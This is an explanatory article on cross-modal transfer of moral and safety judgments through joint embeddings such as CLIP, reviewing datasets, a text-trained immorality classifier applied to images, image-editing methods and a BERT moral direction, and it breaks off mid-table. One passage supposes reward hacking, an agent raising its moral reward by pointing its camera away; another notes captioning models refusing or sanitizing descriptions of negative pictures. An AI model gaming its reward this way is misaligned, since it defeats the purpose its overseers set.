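# Transferring Moral and Safety Judgments from Text to Images, Audio and Video through Joint Embeddings

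## Joint embeddings and machine-learned value judgments

Cross-modal transfer of moral and safety judgments is a machine learning technique in which a program learns from written examples what people consider wrong or unsafe, then applies that learning to another modality (kind of input), such as images, audio or video. The technique became practical after 2021, when OpenAI published CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers of the same length. Because a computer can compare the two kinds of list, a small classifier trained only on sentences can also classify photographs. This is useful for moderating online content. It also bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human values, because most recorded moral judgments are about text and many AI systems now also process images and sound.

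### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text, image or sound in a model. An encoder is the network that produces it. Inputs with similar meanings should receive nearby vectors. EmbeddingGemma 2, a current open encoder from Google, gives every input a vector of 768 numbers. It places text, images, audio and video in the same space, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026).

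The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions score −1. The score depends only on direction, so (6, 8) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4).

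A joint embedding space is a single vector space into which separate encoders map different modalities, so that matching items lie closer together than mismatched ones. The encoders have to be trained together, because two encoders built independently would not produce such a space by chance.

### How CLIP learns

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict each caption word for word, but this was slow because many different texts can accompany the same picture. Predicting the caption's words in no particular order was three times as fast. Matching a batch of images to their captions was a simpler task, and four times as efficient as that.

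One encoder turns each image into a vector, and the other does the same for each caption. A linear map then brings both to the same number of entries, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. A batch of $N$ pairs yields $N$ correct combinations and $N^2 - N$ wrong ones. Training adjusts both encoders to lower this contrastive loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

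Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of a true pair. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities, and CLIP learns it with its other parameters. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$. Each probability adds nothing to the loss when it is 1 and a large amount when it is near 0.

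Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities and a temperature of 0.1:

| | "a man hugs his son" | "two men fighting" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the hug | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Photo of the fight | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For the photo of the hug, dividing by the temperature gives 8, 6 and 5. The exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 148, so the right caption has a probability of 2,981 out of 3,533, or 0.84. The right captions for the other two photos have probabilities of 0.84 and 0.79. Down the columns, the right photos for the three captions have probabilities of 0.94, 0.71 and 0.67. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these six probabilities, which is 0.234.

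Subtracting 0.4 from all nine similarities leaves the loss at 0.234, even though the true pairs fall to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model looks much worse. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in each fraction, so the loss depends only on relative similarity. In the original table, the photo of the hug scores 0.6 with the caption about fighting, the same as the soup scores with its own caption. Training does not directly separate these two scores, because they share neither a row nor a column.

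A similarity of 0.6 has no fixed meaning in CLIP. The loss allows text and image vectors to lie in different regions of the space, so a threshold (the score above which a classifier calls an input immoral or unsafe) that suits one may not suit the other. Schechter Vera and colleagues add small penalties to their own contrastive training to calibrate absolute scores for tasks that use a threshold.

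Small differences in similarity can also change the probabilities a lot. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, where a 0.1 lead in similarity makes the right caption about four times as probable as a wrong one. They let it fall as low as 0.01, where the same lead makes the right caption about 22,000 times as probable. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared every image with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

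Newer models extend the method beyond images and text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Loher, Twu and colleagues, 2026) uses large-scale contrastive learning to put video, audio, images and text into one space. EmbeddingGemma 2, which was trained partly to reproduce that model's vectors, passes all its inputs through a shared network, whereas CLIP processes images and text in separate encoders and compares only their outputs.

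### Predicting a judgment and being right

This training uses no moral labels. People supply those, and a machine-learned value judgment is a label or score that predicts what human raters said about an input. The prediction can be accurate even when the raters are mistaken.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model that predicts moral judgments of everyday situations. The researchers trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, mostly from educated, white Americans. They released the judgments "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness" of them.

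Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) go further in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that even the best possible model would only reproduce what a poll of the original raters would have found at the time. Ethics, they argue, changes through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace. They also hold that a system that issues verdicts is prescribing, whatever its developers call it. Some of the verdicts are not moral judgments. For example, Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is health advice.

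Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. They want to correct the prejudices a model picks up from a crowd by applying general principles of justice, an approach they take from the philosopher John Rawls. That would change the model's outputs, but an accuracy figure would still measure agreement with particular people. Work on images has the same limit. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as agreement with its American and British raters "rather than universal moral correctness". In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) built a detector of inappropriate images on CLIP. They add that its idea of "inappropriate" may come both from the raters and from what CLIP learned from the internet.

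### Moral sentences: ETHICS

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 written examples in five parts. The relevant part covers commonsense morality and contains about 21,000 first-person scenarios, each labeled by whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they describe, as in "I kicked my dog."

Around 10,000 of the scenarios are one or two sentences long. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote them in pairs with similar wording, one clearly wrong and one not. Five other workers labelled each scenario, and it stayed in the dataset if at least four agreed. The remaining 11,000 or so are posts of one to six paragraphs from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with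 at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a post of several paragraphs does not fit.

They used 13,910 scenarios for development, 3,885 for a normal test and 3,964 for a hard test made up of examples on which two small language models did worst.

The filtering makes the labels dependable, but it also makes the questions easy. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and drew on English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. As a check, they had ten workers in India label each short test example, and the majority vote matched the original label 93.9% of the time. They suspect that idioms and misunderstandings explain many of the mismatches. The high agreement is reassuring for clear-cut cases, the only kind the dataset was meant to contain.

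### Moral photographs: SMID and the five foundations

A single label of "wrong" hides the reason for it. Moral Foundations Theory, a framework from psychology, divides moral judgment into five concerns:

| Foundation | Concern | Opposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Care | preventing or relieving suffering | care / harm |
| Fairness | justice, and spotting cheats and exploiters | fairness / cheating |
| Loyalty | sacrifice for the group, and guarding against betrayal | loyalty / betrayal |
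| Authority | respecting and obeying superiors | respect / subversion |
| Purity | avoiding contamination of body or spirit | sanctity / degradation |

Proponents regard the foundations as innate, and some have proposed liberty as a sixth. In *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) take no position on whether the foundations are innate and use the five as a convenient description.

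To build SMID, researchers asked 476 online workers to search Wikimedia Commons and Flickr for pictures of assigned concepts such as "theft", "generosity" or "people behaving immorally". They added 362 images of their own, then dropped images with restrictive licences, famous people, prominent text or logos, and anything that was not a photograph. That left 2,941 pictures.

The raters, 1,812 American online workers and 904 students at the University of Melbourne, scored images from 1 to 5 on eight scales: how pleasant, exciting and moral the image is, and one scale for each foundation. On average, about 35 people rated each image on each scale, and Crone and colleagues made sure that liberals, conservatives and moderates all took part. They count an image as morally bad if its mean moral rating is below 2.5 and as good if it is above 3.5. Schramowski and colleagues count 962 bad images and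 712 good ones, with the other 1,267 in between.

The foundation scales record how much an image made people think about a moral concern such as care, so a photograph of a nurse and a photograph of a beating can both score high. The foundations also overlap, with every pair correlating above 0.5 across the images. Crone and colleagues found only fair agreement between single ratings of morality and poor agreement on the foundations, although the averages over all raters are reliable. A model that predicts SMID well is therefore predicting an average that differs from the judgments of many individual raters.

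### Why transfer, and by what route

The Delphi data contain nearly 600 written judgments for every photograph in SMID. Another large text collection, *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), has 625,000 ethical judgments on 32,000 real-life anecdotes. Image collections have grown slowly since 2018. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 2,528 images in Moralise, a set of real images with moral labels, while *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) reports 2,566 image-text pairs. Park and colleagues used image generators to produce 8,444 images, which they combined with 21,977 written actions for people to rate.

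Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022) explain in *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction* why few image datasets cover immorality broadly. Most older datasets cover one kind, such as violence or pornography, and a model trained on one of them does not generalize well. Collecting a broader dataset is hard because a still image gives raters little context, whereas a writer can state the context in words.

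Applying judgments of text to images assumes that people would judge the picture as they judged the sentence. Earlier psychological work gives some reason to doubt this, since it suggested that words prompt more abstract thinking than images do, and that this may shift which values people stress. Crone and colleagues built SMID partly for this reason.

Researchers can transfer moral judgments from text to images in three ways. Jeong and colleagues train a classifier on the CLIP embeddings of ETHICS scenarios and apply it, unchanged, to the embeddings of images. A second method is to embed written labels, such as a phrase for harmful content and a phrase for harmless content, and check which is closer to the image's embedding. In the third, a captioning model describes the image and a text model judges the description.

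The last of these, a cascade, needs no joint space, and it also works for recordings if a speech recognizer transcribes them. But it requires more computation, and Schechter Vera and colleagues point out that captions miss fine visual detail and transcripts miss non-verbal sounds. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), who needed captions for morally negative pictures in *MoralCLIP*, also noted that most captioning models tend to refuse to describe such pictures or to write a sanitized description.

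### Judging content and acting on the judgment

Each route produces a score, but a system also needs a way to decide how to act on it. A moderation service has to choose a threshold and decide whether to block, blur or warn. A robot that correctly classifies a scene as a beating still has to choose between calling for help, stepping in and leaving, and neither ETHICS nor SMID has labels for that choice. The right response may also not follow from the score, since a newspaper may be right to print a photograph of a massacre even though it shows something terrible.

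Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. By that standard, a classifier that agreed with every rater would still show no moral competence, because it never acts. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that moral predictions could eventually guide systems that do act, by steering what a chatbot writes or discouraging bad actions in an agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. They describe ETHICS as large enough to test a model's moral knowledge but too small to instil it. They also mention the danger of reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose. An agent whose reward depends on a moral score for its camera images could raise that score by pointing the camera at something else.

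## Training a classifier on moral sentences and applying it to images

The most direct way to transfer moral judgments from text to images is to train a small classifier on sentences and then apply it to images. Jeong and colleagues were the first to test this with a broad idea of immorality, not limited to violence or nudity. They used no labelled images to train the classifier, so any correct judgments it made about photographs had to depend on the embedding space shared by CLIP's text and image encoders.

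### How the classifier works

CLIP itself stays frozen, which means that training does not change either encoder. Jeong and colleagues added a small network that takes one embedding and returns one number. For an embedding $t$, it computes

$$\hat{y} = w^{\top}\tanh(Wt + b) + c$$

where training sets the matrix $W$, the vectors $w$ and $b$, and the number $c$. The tanh function squeezes each intermediate value into the range from −1 to 1. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(\hat{y}) = 1/(1+e^{-\hat{y}})$, then turns the output into an immorality score between 0 and 1. Training lowers the binary cross-entropy loss over a batch of $n$ sentences:

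$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\log\sigma(\hat{y}_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(\hat{y}_i)\right)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the ETHICS label for sentence $i$ is "wrong" and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for each sentence. The loss is small when the score is close to the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label.

The researchers ran 100 passes over the ETHICS training set, which has 6,661 short scenarios and 7,249 long Reddit posts. They used dropout, randomly setting about half of the values in the network to zero during training so that the network would not come to depend on a few of them.

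They built three versions, each on a different release of CLIP. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have image encoders of the same "base" size and produce embeddings of 512 numbers. ViT-L/14 has a larger encoder and produces embeddings of 768 numbers. The number after the slash is the width in pixels of the square patches the encoder cuts a picture into.

### One sentence and one picture

Jeong and colleagues give "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" as an example from the training data, where it has the label 1. CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into 512 numbers. Suppose the half-trained network returns 0.4 for them. The sigmoid of 0.4 is 0.60, so the sentence adds 0.51, the negative logarithm of 0.60, to the total loss. Training then shifts the weights to raise the output. At an output of 2, the score would be 0.88 and the sentence would add only 0.13 to the loss. "I cheered loudly at the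 football game" has the label 0, so the same output of 0.4 would add 0.91, and training would lower it.

For a photograph of one man shoving another, the image encoder also produces 512 numbers. The trained network processes them with the same weights it uses for text, without a label indicating whether they came from a sentence or a picture. If CLIP has placed the photograph near sentences such as "I pushed someone", the score should be high. A photograph of a nurse with a patient should be close to "I pushed wheelchair" and get a low score, even though both sentences use the verb "pushed".

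The method therefore needs more than a match between pictures and captions. The direction in the embedding space that separates wrong from harmless sentences must also separate wrong from harmless pictures, and the cut-off must fall in the right place for pictures. Sentences and pictures also differ in viewpoint. An ETHICS label applies to what the narrator did, but a photograph of a shove shows both the man who pushes and the man who falls, and nothing marks either of them as the narrator.

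### Results on text

Jeong and colleagues first tested the classifier on ETHICS scenarios it had not seen, and compared it with models that process only text. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 74.4 | 49.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0 | 47.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.2 | 49.7 |
| Word averaging | 62.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3, given a few examples | 73.3 | 66.0 |
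| BERT-large | 88.5 | 51.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 |

On the normal test, the CLIP versions score well above a word-averaging baseline but 11 to 16 points below RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. On the hard test, they score near chance. Jeong and colleagues suggest that CLIP's text encoder is at a disadvantage because it learned from short, simple image descriptions.

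They also report AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A classifier no better than chance has an AUC of 50%, wherever the threshold is set. The CLIP versions reach 53.5% to 59.2%, against 69% for RoBERTa-large. The researchers do not say which test set these figures come from, but values so close to chance fit the hard test better than the normal one.

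Part of the problem is that the long posts average 417 words, and CLIP's limit cuts them so short that the classifier usually gets the poster's opening question and little of the story. When the researchers reversed the long posts so that the cut kept a different part, accuracy on the normal test fell from 79.4% to 73.8%. They conclude that the start of a post is more informative than the rest.

They also compared long posts with short scenarios. On the normal test, accuracy was 79.4% with long posts and 70.5% with short scenarios, which they take as evidence that longer text gives better moral context. On the hard test, however, accuracy was lower with long posts (42.1%) than with short scenarios (57.1%). This matters for images because a photograph of someone trashing an essay is much closer to "I trashed his essay" than to a Reddit post about a quarrel between roommates.

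The classifier is therefore wrong about at least a fifth of ordinary written scenarios, so its mistakes on images may not all come from the transfer. It could still do better on images than on text, since a photograph of an armed robbery may be easier to classify than a Reddit dispute.

### The image tests and their labels

No existing collection of pictures had labels that matched ETHICS, so Jeong and colleagues adapted five and made a sixth:

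- MS-COCO is a standard collection of everyday photographs. They treated it as a source of mostly harmless images.
- They divided SMID into moral and immoral images, with the cut at a mean rating of 2.4.
- Sexual Intent Detection contains photographs of celebrities. Only the sexually provocative ones counted as immoral.
- Real Life Violence Situations has 1,000 violent and 1,000 non-violent YouTube clips of about five seconds. For the still-image test, they took one frame from each clip.
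- NSFW ("not safe for work") contains pornographic, "sexy", neutral and drawn images, of which they labelled the first two kinds immoral.
- Their own set, Visual Commonsense Immorality, has 2,172 pictures of crimes, antisocial behaviour and pollution.

Some of these labels are questionable. For example, posing for a provocative photograph is not obviously wrong in the sense ETHICS uses. Even a classifier that had learned ETHICS perfectly might disagree with the labels in both sexual sets, so a low score on them could mean either that the classifier learned the wrong thing or that the labels have little to do with ETHICS.

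### A measure that favours recall

The results come as an F-measure, a single number that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are immoral. Recall is the share of immoral images that the classifier flags. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall, the formula is

$$F = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\alpha}{P} + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{R}}$$

Jeong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives recall four times the weight of precision and simplifies the formula to $5PR/(4P+R)$. A classifier with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 scores 0.78, while one with the two values swapped scores 0.55. This weighting is reasonable for a filter if missing an immoral picture is worse than flagging a harmless one, but it can give a high score to a classifier that flags almost everything.

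### Results on images

| Test set | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 0.668 | 0.681 | 0.632 |
| SMID | 0.591 | 0.552 | 0.511 |
| Sexual Intent Detection | 0.434 | 0.724 | 0.431 |
| Real Life Violence Situations | 0.807 | 0.645 | 0.743 |
| NSFW | 0.243 | 0.837 | 0.243 |
| Visual Commonsense Immorality | 0.962 | 0.776 | 0.720 |

The simplest baseline for these numbers is a rule that labels every image immoral. Its recall is 1, and its precision is the share of immoral images in the set. SMID has 962 immoral images out of 2,941, so this rule would score about 0.71. On the violence set, where half the images are violent, it would score 0.83. All three versions of the classifier score lower than this rule on both sets.

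The classifier may still have learned something. Its F-measure of 0.59 on SMID could come from flagging 74% of the photographs at random, but it could also come from a precision of 60% and a recall of 59%, which would be far better than chance when only a third of the photographs are immoral.

The strangest results are for NSFW images, where ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 both score 0.243 and ViT-B/16 scores 0.837. If nearly all the flagged images were sexual, a score of 0.243 means that the classifier flagged about a fifth of the sexual images, and 0.837 means that it flagged at least four fifths. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the classifier does better on violence than on nudity because violent images show actions, as ETHICS sentences do. That cannot explain why one version of CLIP does so well on NSFW images, since the classifiers for all three versions were trained on the same sentences. A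 more likely reason is that a threshold learned from text can fall almost anywhere among the image vectors.

ViT-L/14 was the most accurate version on normal ETHICS text, but it scored lowest on four of the six image sets and tied for lowest on a fifth, so better text accuracy did not bring better transfer. Jeong and colleagues chose ViT-B/32 as their final model after looking at this table. ViT-B/16 has a higher average over the six sets, 0.70 against 0.62, but ViT-B/32 leads on the researchers' own set. Choosing a model by its results on labelled images weakens the claim that the method is zero-shot (needs no labelled examples from the new task or modality), even though the network's weights came only from text.

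### A test set with only immoral images

The score of 0.962 looks like the strongest result, but it comes from a test set of 2,172 pictures that all count as immoral. To make the set, the researchers ran Google Image searches for 25 keywords such as "burglary", "fare evasion" and "water pollution", then removed irrelevant pictures by hand. They took the most serious keywords from the part of the United States Code that covers federal crimes. They describe no matching searches for harmless scenes.

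The set contains no moral images, so the classifier cannot produce false positives and its precision is always 1. The score therefore depends only on recall. Labeling every image immoral would give a score of 1, and a score of 0.962 corresponds to flagging about 95% of them.

MS-COCO can partly fill the gap because it contains almost no immoral images. An F-measure for immoral images makes little sense on such a set, so the MS-COCO figures must be either plain accuracy or an F-measure for moral images. Either way, ViT-B/32 flagged between 33% and 38% of these everyday photographs as immoral, compared with 95% of the immoral pictures. This difference shows that the classifier can distinguish between the two sets, and it is the best evidence for transfer in the paper. The difference is smaller for the other versions. ViT-B/16 flagged 74% to 78% of the immoral pictures and 32% to 37% of the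 everyday ones, while ViT-L/14 flagged 67% to 72% and 37% to 42%.

The two sets of images could differ in style as well as content, since one came from web searches for crimes and nuisances and the other is a curated collection of everyday scenes. A classifier might respond to either difference, which weakens the comparison. A false-alarm rate of a third would make the system useless for filtering ordinary photographs unless the threshold were changed.

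Later test sets contain images labeled morally wrong and images labeled not morally wrong. For its main evaluation, *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* uses 600 synthetic images, balanced between the two labels, and 1,264 real images with the same labels.

### Scores for different kinds of wrongdoing

Jeong and colleagues also averaged the immorality scores of ViT-B/32 for each of the 25 keywords. Felonies averaged 0.858, antisocial behaviour 0.809 and environmental harm 0.762, an order that they consider similar to human intuition. The individual keywords are less convincing:

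| Keyword | Category | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Armed robbery | Felony | 0.895 |
| Burglary | Felony | 0.865 |
| Drowsy driving | Antisocial behaviour | 0.865 |
| Kidnapping | Felony | 0.862 |
| Manspreading | Antisocial behaviour | 0.837 |
| Fly-tipping | Environment | 0.835 |
| Car vandalism | Felony | 0.811 |
| Exam cheating | Antisocial behaviour | 0.784 |
| Public urination | Antisocial behaviour | 0.743 |
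| Space junk | Environment | 0.545 |

The network's average scores rank driving while sleepy above kidnapping, and sitting with one's knees apart on a train above smashing a car. Few people would agree with that order. The network wasn't trained to rank actions by severity, since ETHICS labels are only "wrong" or "not wrong". A high score means that the network is confident an action is wrong, and one can be very confident that a minor offence is wrong. The averages would also be easier to interpret alongside scores for ordinary pictures. For example, air pollution averages 0.762, but the researchers give no figure for a clear sky.

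### Comparison with a classifier trained on images

To see whether training on text was worthwhile, Jeong and colleagues trained ResNet50, an older kind of image network, on the Sexual Intent Detection photographs and tested it on four of the other sets. It did poorly on violence and on their own set, where it scored far below the CLIP classifier.

This supports their point that a narrow image collection makes a poor basis for a general classifier. One would expect a network that had learned only about provocative photographs to do badly at classifying burglary and litter. But the result does not show that sentences are better training material than images, because the two systems also use different encoders, and CLIP had already learned from captioned pictures. A fair comparison would keep the CLIP encoder and train the same small network on the embeddings of images with broad moral labels.

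Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) did something close to this in *Visual moral inference and communication*. They used the same ViT-B/32 image encoder on SMID and fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to 80% of the photographs. On the other 20%, its predictions accounted for 67% of the variation in people's moral ratings. When they gave the regression CLIP embeddings of machine-written captions, the figure was 43%.

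Even a linear model can extract a lot of moral information from the image embeddings once it has rated photographs to learn from, so CLIP's image encoder is probably not the main reason for the weak SMID result of Jeong and colleagues. The more likely cause is what the network learned from ETHICS, or how that applied to image vectors. The two studies use different measures, so the difference between their results doesn't show exactly how much training on text reduces performance.

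### What people thought of the images

Jeong and colleagues also asked 172 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, "How immoral is the image below?" The workers rated 100 images on a five-point scale from "Not at all" to "Extremely". The images came from four sources:

| Source of the images | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Visual Commonsense Immorality | 4.10 |
| ImageNet images flagged by the text-trained classifier | 3.14 |
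| ImageNet images flagged by an earlier CLIP-based method | 2.82 |
| MS-COCO | 1.91 |

The top and bottom rows describe the test sets, not the classifier. They show that people regard the pictures from the Google searches as immoral and the MS-COCO pictures as mostly harmless, so the labels are sound, at least for the sampled images.

The 3.14 rating is for images the classifier itself selected. The researchers used the classifier to search for unlabelled immoral content in the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object. Although they counted an image as immoral only if it scored above 0.9, people found the selected images only moderately immoral overall. The rating was still well above that for MS-COCO, so the classifier was detecting some immoral content. A sample of low-scoring ImageNet images would have been a better control because it would have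 come from the same collection.

Some of the results suggest that the classifier responds to more than the objects in an image. It classed a picture of a hammer as moral and a picture of a person striking with one as immoral. The researchers show similar pairs for syringes, plastic bags and several other objects. These are selected examples, so they do not establish how often the classifier gets such pairs right.

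Jeong and colleagues conclude from the difference between 3.14 and 2.82 that learning from text generalizes better than tuning on a small image dataset, the approach Schramowski and Kersting had used earlier. A difference of 0.32 points is weak support for such a general conclusion. The paper reports no significance test, and each source contributed only 25 images if the 100 were divided evenly. The earlier method was also built to find offensive images, while the raters judged immorality.

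The researchers report using a threshold of 0.9 in "all experiments", but they cannot have used it in the test on their own image set. If 95% of those images had scored above 0.9, the overall average would have been at least 0.857, and the category averages are too low for that. They probably used 0.5 there. The threshold affects how many images a classifier flags, so results at different thresholds are hard to compare.

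### Changing the settings without changing the morals

Jeong and colleagues could have removed the question of thresholds by reporting an AUC for each image set, or by choosing the threshold on a few labelled pictures and testing on the rest, but they did neither. Three of the four later worked on a follow-up, *Localization and Manipulation of Immoral Visual Cues for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2024), which shows how much the technical settings matter. It used the same ViT-B/32 encoder and ETHICS sentences, but with retuned training settings and normalized embeddings, meaning that each vector is divided by its length so that only its direction remains. CLIP's training compares only directions, so the length of a raw vector may not mean the same thing for text and images.

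| Test set | Original classifier | Retuned classifier | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 0.688 | 0.816 | 0.798 |
| SMID | 0.591 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Sexual Intent Detection | 0.434 | 0.732 | 0.774 |
| Real Life Violence Situations | 0.807 | 0.815 | 0.793 |

The MS-COCO score in the original paper is 0.668. The score for sexual images rose by 0.298 without any new moral examples, so the poor original result is not evidence that ETHICS lacks the relevant values. However, the new scores on SMID and the violence set are still lower than the rule that labels every image immoral would get.

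The last column shows that the method also works with ALIGN, another pair of image and text encoders. Park, Moon and colleagues find it surprising that CLIP does slightly better on three of the four sets, because this version of ALIGN was trained on 700 million image-text pairs and CLIP on only 400 million. They suspect that ALIGN does worse because a safety filter removed many immoral pictures from its training data. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the filter's effect, as the two models differ in other ways and the gaps are small. ALIGN also does best on the sexual images, where a safety filter should have hurt its performance most.

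### Finding and editing the immoral parts of a picture

The main purpose of the follow-up was to repair pictures made by image generators. *Ensuring Visual Commonsense Morality for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) first presented the idea, and the 2024 paper develops it. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts. Even when turned on, its built-in safety checker allowed pictures for prompts such as "A child is smoking".

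Their system first finds which part of a picture is responsible for a high immorality score. It makes many copies of the picture, covers different random areas in each, and runs the text-trained classifier on all of them. The importance of a spot is the average score of the copies in which that spot is visible. If copies with a visible gun score high and the others score low, the area around the gun gets a high importance. The system can also measure the importance of each word in the prompt by leaving out words and scoring the new pictures it generates. In the researchers' example, "People shooting a gun at each other", the word "gun" has an importance of 0.7, "people" 0.05 and "other" 0.01.

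The system can then blur the area or replace the content in one of three ways:

- Inpainting erases the area and has an image generator fill it in. In one example, a child's cigarette became an ice cream.
- Word replacement adds a word to the prompt that lowers the score, so that a child with a gun becomes a child with a water gun. The candidates come from Google's search suggestions, which Google already filters.
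- Moral captioning describes the picture with a captioning model trained on MS-COCO and uses the description to guide a new version. That model described a picture of people shooting at each other as "a man wearing a helmet and holding a camera".

Moral captioning thus uses captioning models' tendency to sanitize immoral pictures. That tendency is not reliable, though, since the same model described a torture scene as a man cutting another man's neck with scissors.

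For the evaluation, Park, Moon and colleagues generated pictures from ten prompts and edited each one with all three methods, for a total of 40 pictures. They recruited 178 people to rate the pictures from 1 (not immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral). All three methods lowered the ratings, and inpainting lowered them most.

The classifier's scores for the 40 pictures followed a similar pattern, which the researchers regard as further confirmation that it matches human perception. That argument is partly circular, because the classifier had chosen what to remove. The human ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that the highlighted areas contained what people objected to, at least in blatant scenes of torture, shooting and bleeding. The study did not test replacing a random area of the same size, so some of the improvement may come from repainting any large part of a violent picture.

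Users can also receive an edited picture that strays from their prompt, and the researchers add a penalty during generation to limit this. They partly accept the criticism and describe the edits as alternatives to offer the user, with outright filtering still available for clearly immoral prompts.

### Use since 2025

No independent group appears to have repeated the image experiment with better controls. Zhu and colleagues cite both papers as methods for filtering out immoral content, but trained their own model on rated photographs to predict finer differences in moral judgment.

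Researchers who work on safer image generators mostly use other detectors. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) names two as standard: NudeNet, which detects only nudity, and Q16, the CLIP-based detector of inappropriate images by Schramowski and colleagues. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) still combines these two to count harmful images, and also reports results from LlavaGuard, a newer safety classifier. The 2025 paper found fixed detectors too limited for categories such as propaganda and self-harm. It replaced them with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, and used a written prompt to check whether an image fell into any of ten categories.

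The classifier of Jeong and colleagues gives each picture one score for immorality in general, whereas a written question can specify what to look for. *MM-SCALE* pairs each picture with several possible actions, so the right answer depends on how the action fits the scene. A system that scores only the picture would have to rate all those actions the same.

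## Scoring images against written value labels and goals

Researchers can also score a picture directly by its similarity to a written label, such as "something negative". This method needs no classifier trained on thousands of moral sentences, but it works only if the model learned to separate good from bad during its ordinary training. Some early evidence that models can learn this came from a text-only model.

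### A moral direction in BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a direction in its embedding space with acceptable actions at one end and unacceptable ones at the other. They chose 54 verbs, ranging from "murder" through "go" to "congratulate". They put each verb into question templates such as "Should I ...?" and "Is it okay to ...?", and averaged the embeddings of the resulting questions.

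They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If $m$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $u$ is the embedding of a phrase, the phrase's moral score is

$$\text{score}(u) = u \cdot m$$

The researchers divided every score by the largest absolute score, that of "killing people", so all scores lie between −1 and 1. Once $m$ is fixed, the same multiplication gives a score for any phrase.

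This calculation uses no moral labels, but the choice of verbs is a weak form of labelling. Schramowski and colleagues took the verbs from lists that an earlier method had ranked as positive or negative, and added neutral ones. When they used random verbs instead, the scores correlated only moderately or not at all with human answers. Even with the chosen verbs, the moral direction accounts for 25.64% of the variation among the embeddings. This is the largest single share, though the paper calls it "the majority".

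To check the scores, the researchers put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 students in Darmstadt and to 234 online workers from ten countries. The correlation between BERT's scores and the answers was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the workers, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the human columns below, 1 means that everyone said yes and −1 that everyone said no:

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online workers |
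|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
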